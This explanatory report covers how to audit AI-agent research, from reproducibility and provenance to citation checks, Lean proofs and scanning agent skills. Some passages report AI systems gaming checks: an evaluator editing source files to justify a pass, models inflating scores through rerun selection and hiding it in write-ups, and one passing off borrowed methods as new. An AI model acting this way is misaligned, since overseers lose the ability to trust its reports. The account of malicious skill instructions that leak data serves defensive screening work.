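*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for laboratory experiments that also works here. Before the test, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest average difference that would not matter. Two sets of runs count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their average difference lies inside the margin.

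For North, the auditor might choose a margin of two admissions. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 1.8 and the new runs average 0.6 lower than the old ones. With 20 runs in each set, the 95% confidence interval goes from −1.8 to 0.6, so the two sets are equivalent. With only five runs in each, it goes from −3.2 to 2.0, and the auditor can't tell whether they are equivalent.

Repeated runs can miss a rare failure. If all 20 runs put the same district first, the workflow could still put another district first as often as 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

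Another approach is to save every prompt and response, then rerun the rest of the program on the saved responses. Acharya and colleagues' automated audit replayed 540 runs this way, and every replay matched the original byte for byte. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a single command that rebuilds four figures and a table from saved records, without calling a model or using the network, and checks that they are identical to those in the manuscript. A replay shows that the results follow from the model's recorded answers. Testing whether the model would give those answers again requires new calls, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

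Keeping the model out of the calculations is simpler where possible. In Xu and Yang's system, Claude assigns tasks and interprets error messages, while fixed code prepares the data and computes the estimates, so the same version of the code gives the same numbers from the same inputs. The system succeeded on 87% of 92 political science studies, and on all of those with accessible data and code. The perfect score is partly due to Xu and Yang turning recurring failures into new rules between runs. For the 25 newest studies, they compared their estimates with the output of the original authors' code but did not check that output against the published numbers.

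### How often researchers' own code reproduces

Research code written by people often fails when rerun, so a failed rerun alone is weak evidence about AI. Miske and colleagues studied papers from 2009 to 2018 and found available data for only about a quarter of them. According to the Center for Open Science, they tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. These rates were 77% and 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% and 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

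*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) found a similar pattern in 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% were from the raw data, because the teams also had to repeat the cleaning and exclusions.

In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to run 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, spending up to an hour on errors unrelated to the software setup. Two ran and gave the expected results, and two more might have done so with more time. Of the other 15, 11 lacked data files. With such a small sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

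Two older studies are much larger but now mainly of historical interest. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports on 15,817 Python notebooks. Most did not run, but 73% of those that did gave identical results. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study of GitHub notebooks that ran the cells in the order users had last run them instead of from top to bottom. This may have affected the results.

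| Code rerun | Ran | Matched the original |
|---|---|---|
| 143 social science papers, 2009–2018 | not given | 54% precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| 64 psychology articles, 2024–2025, from final data | not given | 58.2% fully |
| The same articles, from raw data | not given | 28.4% fully |
| 19 notebooks from *Nature*, 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| History: 15,817 biomedical notebooks | 1,203 (7.6%) | 879 (5.6%) |
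| History: over 800,000 GitHub notebooks | 24% | 4% |

Journal transparency policies seem to improve reproducibility. A later version of *Scaling Reproducibility* covers 384 political science studies. The share whose published estimates the system could fully reproduce rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted a transparency policy to 79.8% afterwards. Among papers with accessible materials, the share was 94.4%.

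In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. That count includes discrepancies in appendices and may include false alarms, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions are wrong.

These rates can't be compared directly with the share of generated projects that run in a clean environment, because that test doesn't require the results to match anything. But the rates do suggest checking first that an agent's project includes the raw data, or instructions for getting them, and the code for every step between the raw data and the final table.

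### Blocking only the affected outputs

When a check fails, some of the project's outputs may be unaffected, so the auditor may not need to withhold the whole project. A graph of the steps shows which outputs depend on the failed one. Suppose the asthma project also produces a comparison of admissions with pollution and a map of pollution by district.

```
hospital file ------> district totals -----> Top-5 table
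                            |
                            v
                   pollution comparison
                            ^
                            |
pollution readings -> district averages ---> pollution map
```

An arrow means that one step uses the result of another. The bug in `top_districts` gives North 50 admissions instead of 110, so the district totals add up to 140 while the hospital file adds up to 200. A check that compares the two sums fails.

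The Top-5 table and the pollution comparison both use the district totals, so the auditor blocks them. The map uses only the pollution readings, so it can be released if it passes its own checks. Once someone corrects the function, the project has to recompute the totals, the table and the comparison, but not the map.

This method depends on a complete graph. If the map also shaded districts by admissions and the graph lacked an arrow for that dependency, the auditor would release a faulty map. The safest source for the arrows is a *provenance record*, which lists the inputs, code and steps that produced each output. It should give the exact version of every file that a step used, because the plan may have specified a different version.

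Acharya and colleagues built a controller that automates these decisions. Each attempt at a step creates a new version of its result, and the controller keeps the failed ones. If a required check fails or can't run, the controller blocks that version and everything computed from it. Its next action depends on the problem and the policy in use, such as the experiment's fixed rules.

- After a temporary fault, such as a server error, it retries the step. A retry would not help the asthma project, because the function would return 140 again.
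- If an input is out of date or someone has corrected it, the controller recomputes the step and everything that depends on it.
- For other failures it tries an approved alternative method, and then a repair.
- If nothing works or the budget runs out, it withholds the output.
- If the evidence of a fault arrives after release, it retracts the output.

Before releasing an output, the controller rechecks everything that output was derived from. It then writes a list of released versions, which users should rely on instead of the files in the folder.

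In one trial case, the workflow compared methods for finding genetic variants. The source table had two labels swapped, and none of the required checks could detect the swap. All seven steps ran, and the unreleased report gave 50 base pairs as the best value for one setting. After the table was corrected, the controller marked all seven results invalid and recomputed them, and the new report gave 100 base pairs.

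### What the controller achieved

Acharya and colleagues tested the controller on two workflows, the variant comparison and a simple epidemic model. Each workflow has a shared first step and two branches that produce separate outputs. They prepared 60 test cases, so there were 120 outputs to release. Some cases were sound, and others contained a planted fault, such as a silent error in one branch, an outdated input or a mistake in the shared step. A separate program judged whether each released output was valid.

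The table compares seven policies. The second column leaves out outputs that the controller later retracted. Optional checks cost extra, and the last column gives the average cost per case in the experiment's own units.

| Policy | Valid outputs released (of 120) | Invalid outputs released | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run all checks, block only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
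| Recover by fixed rules, with no optional checks | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| Estimate risk from the output alone | 51 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Estimate risk from the output and its ancestors | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Recover by fixed rules, with all optional checks | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Recover by fixed rules, with random optional checks | 101 | 3 | 21.8 |

Blocking only the affected branch saved 16 valid outputs that stopping everything would have lost. Recovery added more, but without optional checks the controller also released 37 invalid outputs. The fixed rules were meant to call for optional checks when a result looked doubtful, but the trigger never fired.

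The risk policies estimate the probability *p* that an output is invalid. Releasing an invalid output incurs a loss of 180 units, 150 for the harm and 30 for leaving the user without a valid result. Withholding any output incurs a loss of 30. Release is therefore better when 180*p* < 30, or *p* < 1/6. At an estimated risk of 10%, the expected loss from release is 18, so the controller releases the output. At 20% it is 36, so the controller checks further or withholds it.

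Using risk estimates based on ancestors cut the number of optional checks by 31% compared with running them all, but it lost 12 valid outputs. Acharya and colleagues could not show that the estimates placed the checks better than chance, because the difference between zero and three invalid outputs is too small. A team whose checks take few resources should run all of them.

Adding a language model did not help. Three open models took turns choosing repairs and reviewing releases. Two made no difference to the results, and the third, Gemma 3, reduced the valid outputs under the better risk policy from 100 to 84. The models approved all 846 outputs they reviewed, including 132 invalid ones. However, they saw only outputs that had already passed the required checks, and they had been instructed to approve such outputs. The experiment therefore did not measure how well models can review results.

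The results may not carry over to real projects. The 60 cases came from only 16 groups of related cases, and all the faults were synthetic. The same team designed the faults and the checks meant to catch them, and in development the optional checks raised no false alarms. Real checks will miss some faults and flag some sound results. None of the 119 outputs released with all optional checks was invalid, but even if those outputs had been independent, the true rate of invalid outputs could be up to 2.5%.

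The controller also retracted some valid outputs because it applied each late correction to the whole step, even if it had already replaced the faulty version. With all optional checks on, it retracted seven valid outputs this way. A controller that applied corrections to specific versions would have kept them.

### Records for physical equipment

In a self-driving laboratory, software plans experiments, runs them on robots and instruments, and uses the measurements to choose the next experiment. An auditor can't restore a used chemical sample the way a program can reload a file, so the provenance record has to capture what the equipment did. Zhang and colleagues' release checklist covers the following.

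| Part of the record | What it must hold |
|---|---|
| Code | Code and data-format versions, and checksums of any trained models |
| Equipment | Device inventory, driver versions, calibration files, units and clock differences |
| Settings | Task scripts, safety limits, random seeds and the model's sampling settings |
| Events | Measurements, proposed and executed actions, device responses, human interventions and how the run ended |
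| Replay | Checks of the data format and devices, and replays in software, in simulation and, where possible, on the equipment |
| Results | Scripts that rebuild the tables and figures, and a list of any hardware that was unavailable |

Calibration files matter because a sensor's reading can be wrong. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a run recorded at 80 °C took place at 78 °C, and another laboratory that heats to a true 80 °C will run a different experiment. Clock differences matter because a camera and a heater may timestamp their data from separate clocks. Without a correction, the record could show a colour change before the heating that caused it.

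The record must also separate what the software requested from what happened. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a command that a device has *accepted* from one that it has *completed*. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a US X-ray laboratory. They advise logging every tool call with its inputs and result, and they don't accept an agent's statement that it has finished as a substitute.

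A software replay can confirm the order of events and recompute the results from the recorded measurements, but only a new experiment can show whether the equipment would produce those measurements again. Zhang and colleagues want laboratories to set the acceptable difference in advance, based on the devices' precision.

Most of this is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues have built the control software and a basic log of commands and device events, but they have not yet tested replay from end to end or moved experiments between devices. Someone with privileged access could alter the current log, so an auditor would need a protected copy.

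## Checking citations, data and methods for scientific integrity

Checks for *scientific integrity* look for faults such as a citation to a study that doesn't exist or a conclusion that the data can't support. A project can have these faults even if it produces the same output on every run. A program can complete the checks that need only a lookup or simple arithmetic. When a check depends on what the science means, a program can do little more than collect evidence for a person to judge.

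### Lookups and arithmetic

The easiest check is whether a cited work exists. A program looks up the reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, in the Crossref registry or in PubMed, an index of medical literature. It then compares the title, authors and year on record with those in the reference, because an invented reference can carry the DOI of another article. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found invented references are becoming more common. The lookup also flags some real works, since many reports and older books have no DOI, so someone should search for a missing work before calling it invented.

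A program can also check whether the numbers in the text match the output. It finds the value behind each number, repeats any rounding or calculation, and compares the results. Suppose the asthma table gives North 90 admissions in 2015 and 110 in 2025, a rise of 22%. If the text gives 18%, the agent has divided the increase by the wrong year's figure. Counts should also add up. A study that starts with 5,200 admissions and excludes 150 duplicates and 90 records without a district must analyse 4,960.

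Nam and colleagues traced the numbers in three medical manuscripts that Claude had written with their toolkit, MedSci Skills. Of 136 numerical claims, 74 exactly matched a value in the saved tables and 48 were rounded or derived from one. The other 14 matched nothing, so a person would have to find out where they came from.

A report can copy a number correctly from the output and still describe it wrongly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes an agent's report on how language models handle instructions in several languages. The report presented one neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but the score came from translation alone. A human reviewer noticed the error, which an automated evaluator missed.

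### Sources and data

To check that a source supports a sentence, someone has to open the source and compare the sentence with the relevant passage. The passage should cover the same population and outcome, and make a claim at least as strong. If the asthma project cites a study of adults in one city as evidence that pollution causes childhood asthma nationwide, a lookup will confirm that the study exists, but someone has to read it to see that it doesn't support the claim.

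A model can do the first reading. Making the model quote the passage it relies on helps, because a program can then confirm that the quotation is in the source, and a person only has to judge whether the quotation supports the sentence.

Models that check papers may report things the papers don't contain. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, summarises a study in which models checked 52 life-science papers for reported practices such as randomization and blinding. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was about 90% accurate, compared with about 86% for a single human reviewer. But the models tended to record a practice as present when the paper didn't mention it. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and the researchers held back only 15 papers for validation. If the same bias affects citation checks, an auditor should trust "unsupported" verdicts more than "supported" ones.

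To check that the data are real, the auditor first downloads a fresh copy of each file from the named source and compares checksums. The auditor also searches the code for data typed in by hand and for random-number functions that create records instead of sampling them. Suppose the agent could not open the 2015 hospital file, made up some plausible admissions to test its code, and never replaced them. With a fixed seed, the Top-5 table would come out the same every time, but anyone who compared the file with the official one would easily see that the data were fake. This scenario is plausible because many agents in Matter's experiments wrote fake packages when they could not get the real ones.

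A checksum can't reveal that a hospital miscounted its patients or that somebody altered the records before publication. Bai and colleagues mention a researcher at a leading university who lost their job over manipulated behavioural data. Finding that kind of fraud usually takes someone who can ask for the original records and knows what real ones look like.

### Methods and conclusions

Before opening the code, a reviewer can write down what the question requires, including the population, the comparison and the main rival explanations. The reviewer then checks whether the analysis addresses each one. For the asthma project, one rival explanation is smoking. If districts with dirty air also have more smokers, leaving smoking out of the analysis will make pollution appear responsible for illness that tobacco caused.

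Medicine has reporting guidelines, such as STROBE for observational studies, that turn part of this work into a checklist. A program can check that a manuscript addresses each item, but a fully reported method may still be unsuitable. Rules that go further tend to give wrong results. One rule in MedSci Skills checks for missing *confounders*, factors like smoking that can distort a comparison. It reported a confounder missing from a study of obesity and diabetes, although the analysis included it. The rule was designed for a table dividing people by obesity, but the study's table divided them by diabetes.

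The last check is whether each conclusion follows from the result it rests on. The reviewer asks whether the result could be right and the conclusion wrong. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have found the part of a language model responsible for a certain skill. The agent's report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" this hypothesis, even though in the agent's own test that part retained −4.2% of the model's performance, a slight effect in the wrong direction.

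Fixed rules can catch a few such errors from the wording. The obesity study measured everyone at a single time, so it could not show who would develop diabetes later. One MedSci rule flagged prognostic language in the study's conclusion, which the team then rewrote. The same rule flagged Nam and colleagues' own article, although it only discusses prognostic claims.

### Testing the rules on planted defects

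MedSci Skills has 21 rule-based detectors. To test them, Nam and colleagues planted one defect at a time in a copy of the three manuscripts or in a small made-up file, and ran the detector meant for that defect. The detectors caught all 27 defects and did not raise the same flags on the clean copies. A Claude model, prompted once to find every problem it could, caught 11 of them.

| Type of defect | Planted | Caught by rules | Caught by the model |
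|---|---|---|---|
| Style conventions | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Analysis code | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Citations and bibliography | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sample sizes and other arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Naming of reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Conclusion beyond the study's design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promised analysis missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The comparison is unfair to the model. A third of the defects were matters of style, such as too many em dashes, which few reviewers would report as errors. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the analysis scripts and the bibliography file were mostly invisible to a reviewer who read only the manuscript. The model caught 9 of the 11 defects that remain after excluding the style defects, the code defects and the two defects in the bibliography file.

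The detectors' perfect score also doesn't show what share of real errors they would find. The same team wrote the detectors and planted the defects, and each detector only had to find the defect it was built for. The team planted 17 kinds of defect, several of them in all three manuscripts. Nam and colleagues compare the test to a regression suite, the set of tests programmers rerun to make sure that working features still work. The sample files that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for their skill rules have the same limitation.

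The test omitted two of the most important defects, an invented DOI and a wrong list of authors, because detecting them requires a live lookup. The absence of false alarms also doesn't mean much, because the three manuscripts had already been through the toolkit and the team had corrected faults it flagged.

A better test would use errors that other people had found in real manuscripts and would also give the model the scripts and bibliography. Nam and colleagues plan a study in which independent reviewers classify each flag as a true defect, a false alarm or a warning that needs no action. Until that study is done, the best reason to use such rules is that they cost almost nothing to run and give an exact location that a person can check.

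### Rerunning the experiments behind a report

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs the code behind a piece of research instead of only reading about it. They tried it on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Several agents running in Claude Code share the work.

1. One compares the plan, the code and the written report.
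2. Another runs the code and looks for errors.
3. A third repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares its results with the reported ones.
4. Others test whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

Each agent fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The whole evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

The test covered 30 projects: ten in which an agent had repeated a published study, ten in which an agent had worked on an open question, and ten by human researchers. Three members of the team applied the same checklists by hand, with one person on each project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items in every part of the evaluation. The three reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the reviewers had missed.

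Most of the 51 issues were in reproducing the results and testing them in new settings, the parts that take people longest. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The human reviewer found nothing wrong with that result.

Some of the 51 may not be real errors. The human reviewers, who rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, were also its developers. Some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant, while the reviewers accepted them. It also had three chances to mark each item as failed, while the reviewers had one. A second human reviewer would probably have found some of the 51 as well, so we can't tell from this test how much an agent adds compared with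 another person.

The evidence that running the code matters is stronger. When MechEvalAgent could not run the code or had only the report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no items. It tended to mark too many items as failed when it couldn't test them.

MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's, while people averaged 2.2 hours. It needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change. An auditor can avoid the problem by giving the evaluator a disposable copy and comparing it with the original afterwards.

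### What reviewers found wrong with agents' own research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked alone, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

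One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt. Its reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main personality traits by hand, had trained on a small dataset with little justification, and had used a measure that might be circular. The other paper was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried six statistics it had designed, none of which worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing dense and hard to follow.

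Both papers would probably have passed simpler checks. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had supplied code to reproduce every result. The serious faults were in the choice of data and methods, and in the conclusions.

The agents had also asked AI models to review their papers. These reviews listed many of the faults the experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were poor, we can't tell whether it would have recommended accepting a good one.

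The study can't give a failure rate because it covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found actively misleading write-ups. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method for language models that would match one from a recent paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

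Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, so reporting only that run makes the method look useful. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention Sol's reruns.

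The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human method in training, based its own method on a partial copy of it without acknowledging the source. Looking up the listed citations can't catch this, because the source isn't among them.

An auditor needs the log of every run as well as the final report. If the log has 40 training runs and the report describes one, the auditor should ask how the agent chose that run and repeat the final method with new seeds. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' immigration study did not have such a log.

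### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step, so a completed proof that compiles establishes the theorem exactly as the code states it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI promises more in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

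OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the faulty step.

A checked proof also removes the worry about selective reporting. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the results cover roughly one in eleven. In an experiment, unreported failures like these could mean that the successes were luck, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve.

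Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it.

A statement weaker than the intended one is a greater danger to an auditor, because it can have a valid proof. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

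The auditor's first job is to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper. An expert can often do this quickly, but sometimes the statement depends on long definitions. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, the definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them all.

The next step is to compile the code in an isolated environment, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. Large projects can be difficult to compile. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. It is also worth using an up-to-date version of Lean, because the part that verifies proofs has had a bug.

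### Sound work and valuable work

A correct proof can still establish only a trivial theorem. Hullman (2026) makes a similar point about automated review in general in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, which distinguishes *integrity filtering* from *epistemic filtering*. Integrity filtering checks whether a work is what it claims to be, for instance whether its citations are real and its code reproduces its results. Epistemic filtering uses machine-detectable signals to judge how good the science is.

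Hullman accepts the first use but objects to developers sliding from it into the second. A paper that fails an integrity check has a definite fault, but passing shows only that the fault is absent. Developers then add signals such as preregistration (committing to an analysis before seeing the data), replication in new data, and agreement between different analyses. Each of these can mislead. A result may hold across many datasets because all of them leak the answer to the model. If 80 of 100 alternative analyses agree, the result doesn't have an 80% chance of being true, because someone chose those analyses rather than sampling them at random. A good idea can also look weak at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system was initially less accurate than the one it replaced.

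Hullman also lists statistical significance as a signal, and MechEvalAgent's checklist includes it. If a reviewer takes that item to require a significant result, a careful study that found no effect would fail it.

Filters also change what researchers do. If a venue rewards robustness checks, authors have reason to spend more time on them and less on better theory, which no program scores. Agents could adapt much faster than people, since an agent can revise a paper against a checklist until the paper passes.

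The case for automated filtering rests on the volume of submissions. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Their reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project, and at that rate checking all of the 2025 submissions would take about 47,000 hours. Hullman describes a possible "death spiral" in which overloaded reviewers make more arbitrary decisions, which encourages authors to submit more poor work. Human review is already inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

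Hullman does not want to ban AI from review, and the volume of submissions is a convincing reason to use it for integrity checks. A program can return a submission that cites an invented reference before any person spends time on it, provided the author can contest the result. Volume is a much weaker reason to use AI to rank work by its apparent quality, because a fast filter that selects the wrong papers makes the problem worse.

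Hullman thinks that showing such signals to a human reviewer instead of acting on them doesn't fully solve this, because they still direct the reviewer's attention. Hullman wants developers to state what each signal is meant to show, under what assumptions, and how it should affect the decision. For the asthma project, a useful flag might include the fact that the pollution estimate changes sign without the North district, and that this matters if the paragraph's claim covers the whole country. The reviewer would have nothing to assess in a robustness score of 6 out of 10.

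## Screening agent skills with scanners and with live runs

Suppose the analyst turns the asthma project into an agent skill so that other health authorities' agents can produce the same table. Its SKILL.md file contains instructions for the agent to read an access key from the computer's settings, download the latest hospital file, run the ranking script and show the result. Anyone screening the skill has to judge those instructions as well as the script.

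A skill's written instructions can do harm even if it contains no code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising a spreadsheet. Its last step is to upload the file to an outside address for validation, which could leak the data. Written instructions can also spread mistakes, such as the invented `react-codeshift` command.

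The effect of an instruction depends on the agent that reads it. An agent without network access can't upload the spreadsheet, a cautious one may ask the user first, and another may upload it immediately.

Legitimate skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports a text search of 64,324 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. The search found signs of shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in 58% of the skills and of network access in 57%. K-Dense, a company that publishes skills for scientists, lists credentials that a laboratory's agent might reach, such as a key to unpublished data or a cloud account with patient images. A password-stealing program and an ordinary database client both read a key and connect to a server, but they differ in where the key goes and whether the user agreed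 to send it there.

### What the scanners read

Public registries use three kinds of scanner. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe one of each on ClawHub.

A malware database checks the skill's files against known threats. VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, along with the reputations of web addresses, and reports how many engines flagged a threat. ClawHub's *Senior Security* page, for example, shows 64 out of 64 clean. This check is good at finding known malware in bundled programs, but it doesn't assess whether the instructions give an agent too much authority.

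A rule matcher searches a skill's code and text for suspicious patterns and reports a code for each match. On ClawHub, the most common matches were for dangerous commands, access to credentials and exposed secrets. The rules don't take the skill's purpose into account.

A model reviewer reads a skill's instructions and judges whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines a model with rules, and reports a risk score and a list of concerns, such as unnecessary permissions.

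Combining rules with a model doesn't always reduce false alarms. Cisco's Skill Scanner adds the model's findings to those of the rules, so the model can add false alarms but can't remove any. SkillSpector has a model review all the findings and discard those it can't confirm. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this review cut SkillSpector's false alarms from 17.3% of benign skills to 7.0% with Qwen3.6, but raised them to 22.2% with GPT-5.4.

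Some catalogues don't scan at all. SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, has no scanner.

### Accuracy on labelled skills

Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table shows some of the results, with the model's cost estimated from public prices.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Time per skill | Model cost per skill |
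|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 s | none |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules | 36.1% | 12.0% | 4 s | none |
| SkillSpector | rules | 52.0% | 17.3% | 1 s | none |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69 s | $0.0004 |
| SkillSpector | rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 21 s | $0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | agent with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 110 s | $0.55 |
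| skill-vetter | agent with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 s | $0.001 |

The scanners that use a model did much better, but a more expensive model didn't always help. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter cost about $0.51 per skill and flagged 30.8% of benign skills. Skill-vetter had the best overall score, but no registry in the study uses it.

These rates probably overstate how well the scanners would perform in practice. Researchers had written 643 of the malicious skills for testing, and scores tended to be lower on skills from real registries. Malicious skills also made up 60% of the test set, whereas ClawHub's automated review classified only 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious. If 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, skill-vetter would catch about 28 of them and flag about 628 benign skills, so fewer than one in 20 flagged skills would be malicious.

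The scanners that used a model missed malicious skills 1,243 times. In 934 of those misses, the scanner had found a problem but dismissed it or rated it too mild to block. A reviewer should therefore read the individual findings even when the overall verdict is a pass.

### Three scanners on the same skills

Xiong and Zhang compared the scan results that ClawHub published in June 2026. For 61,990 skills, they had a verdict from each of three scanners: a model reviewer, a rule matcher and VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446.

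To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed copies of the exact versions that ClawHub had scanned. They could match only 276 skills to an archive from March. They sampled 180 of these, 80 with at least one scanner flag and 100 with none. Two annotators, with seven and five years' experience, labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, even if it wasn't malicious. In the end they flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

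The table gives each scanner's accuracy against those labels, weighted to represent all 276 skills, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Scanner | Flags that were correct | Skills deserving a flag that it caught | Other skills that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer | 67% (56–78) | 61% (53–70) | 81% (76–87) |
| Rule matcher | 75% (57–92) | 22% (17–27) | 95% (92–99) |
| VirusTotal | 51% (39–63) | 25% (19–31) | 85% (81–88) |

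A clean result from all three scanners was also weak evidence. The annotators' labels imply that 24% of the skills with no flags should have had one. These rates may not hold for the whole registry, because none of the 276 skills had changed since March.

### Why they disagree

VirusTotal mostly detects known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector detects broad permissions and poor disclosure. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results for 67,453 ClawHub skills with the registry's own verdicts. Of the 206 skills the registry labeled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 it labeled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal flagged 13%.

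The comparison can't show which scanner is more accurate, because nearly all of the registry's verdicts came from an OpenAI model that had seen the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

Two of their examples show how much disclosure matters. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry passed it because its description discloses this. Another skill, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls a Roku television device. The registry called it suspicious because it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear.

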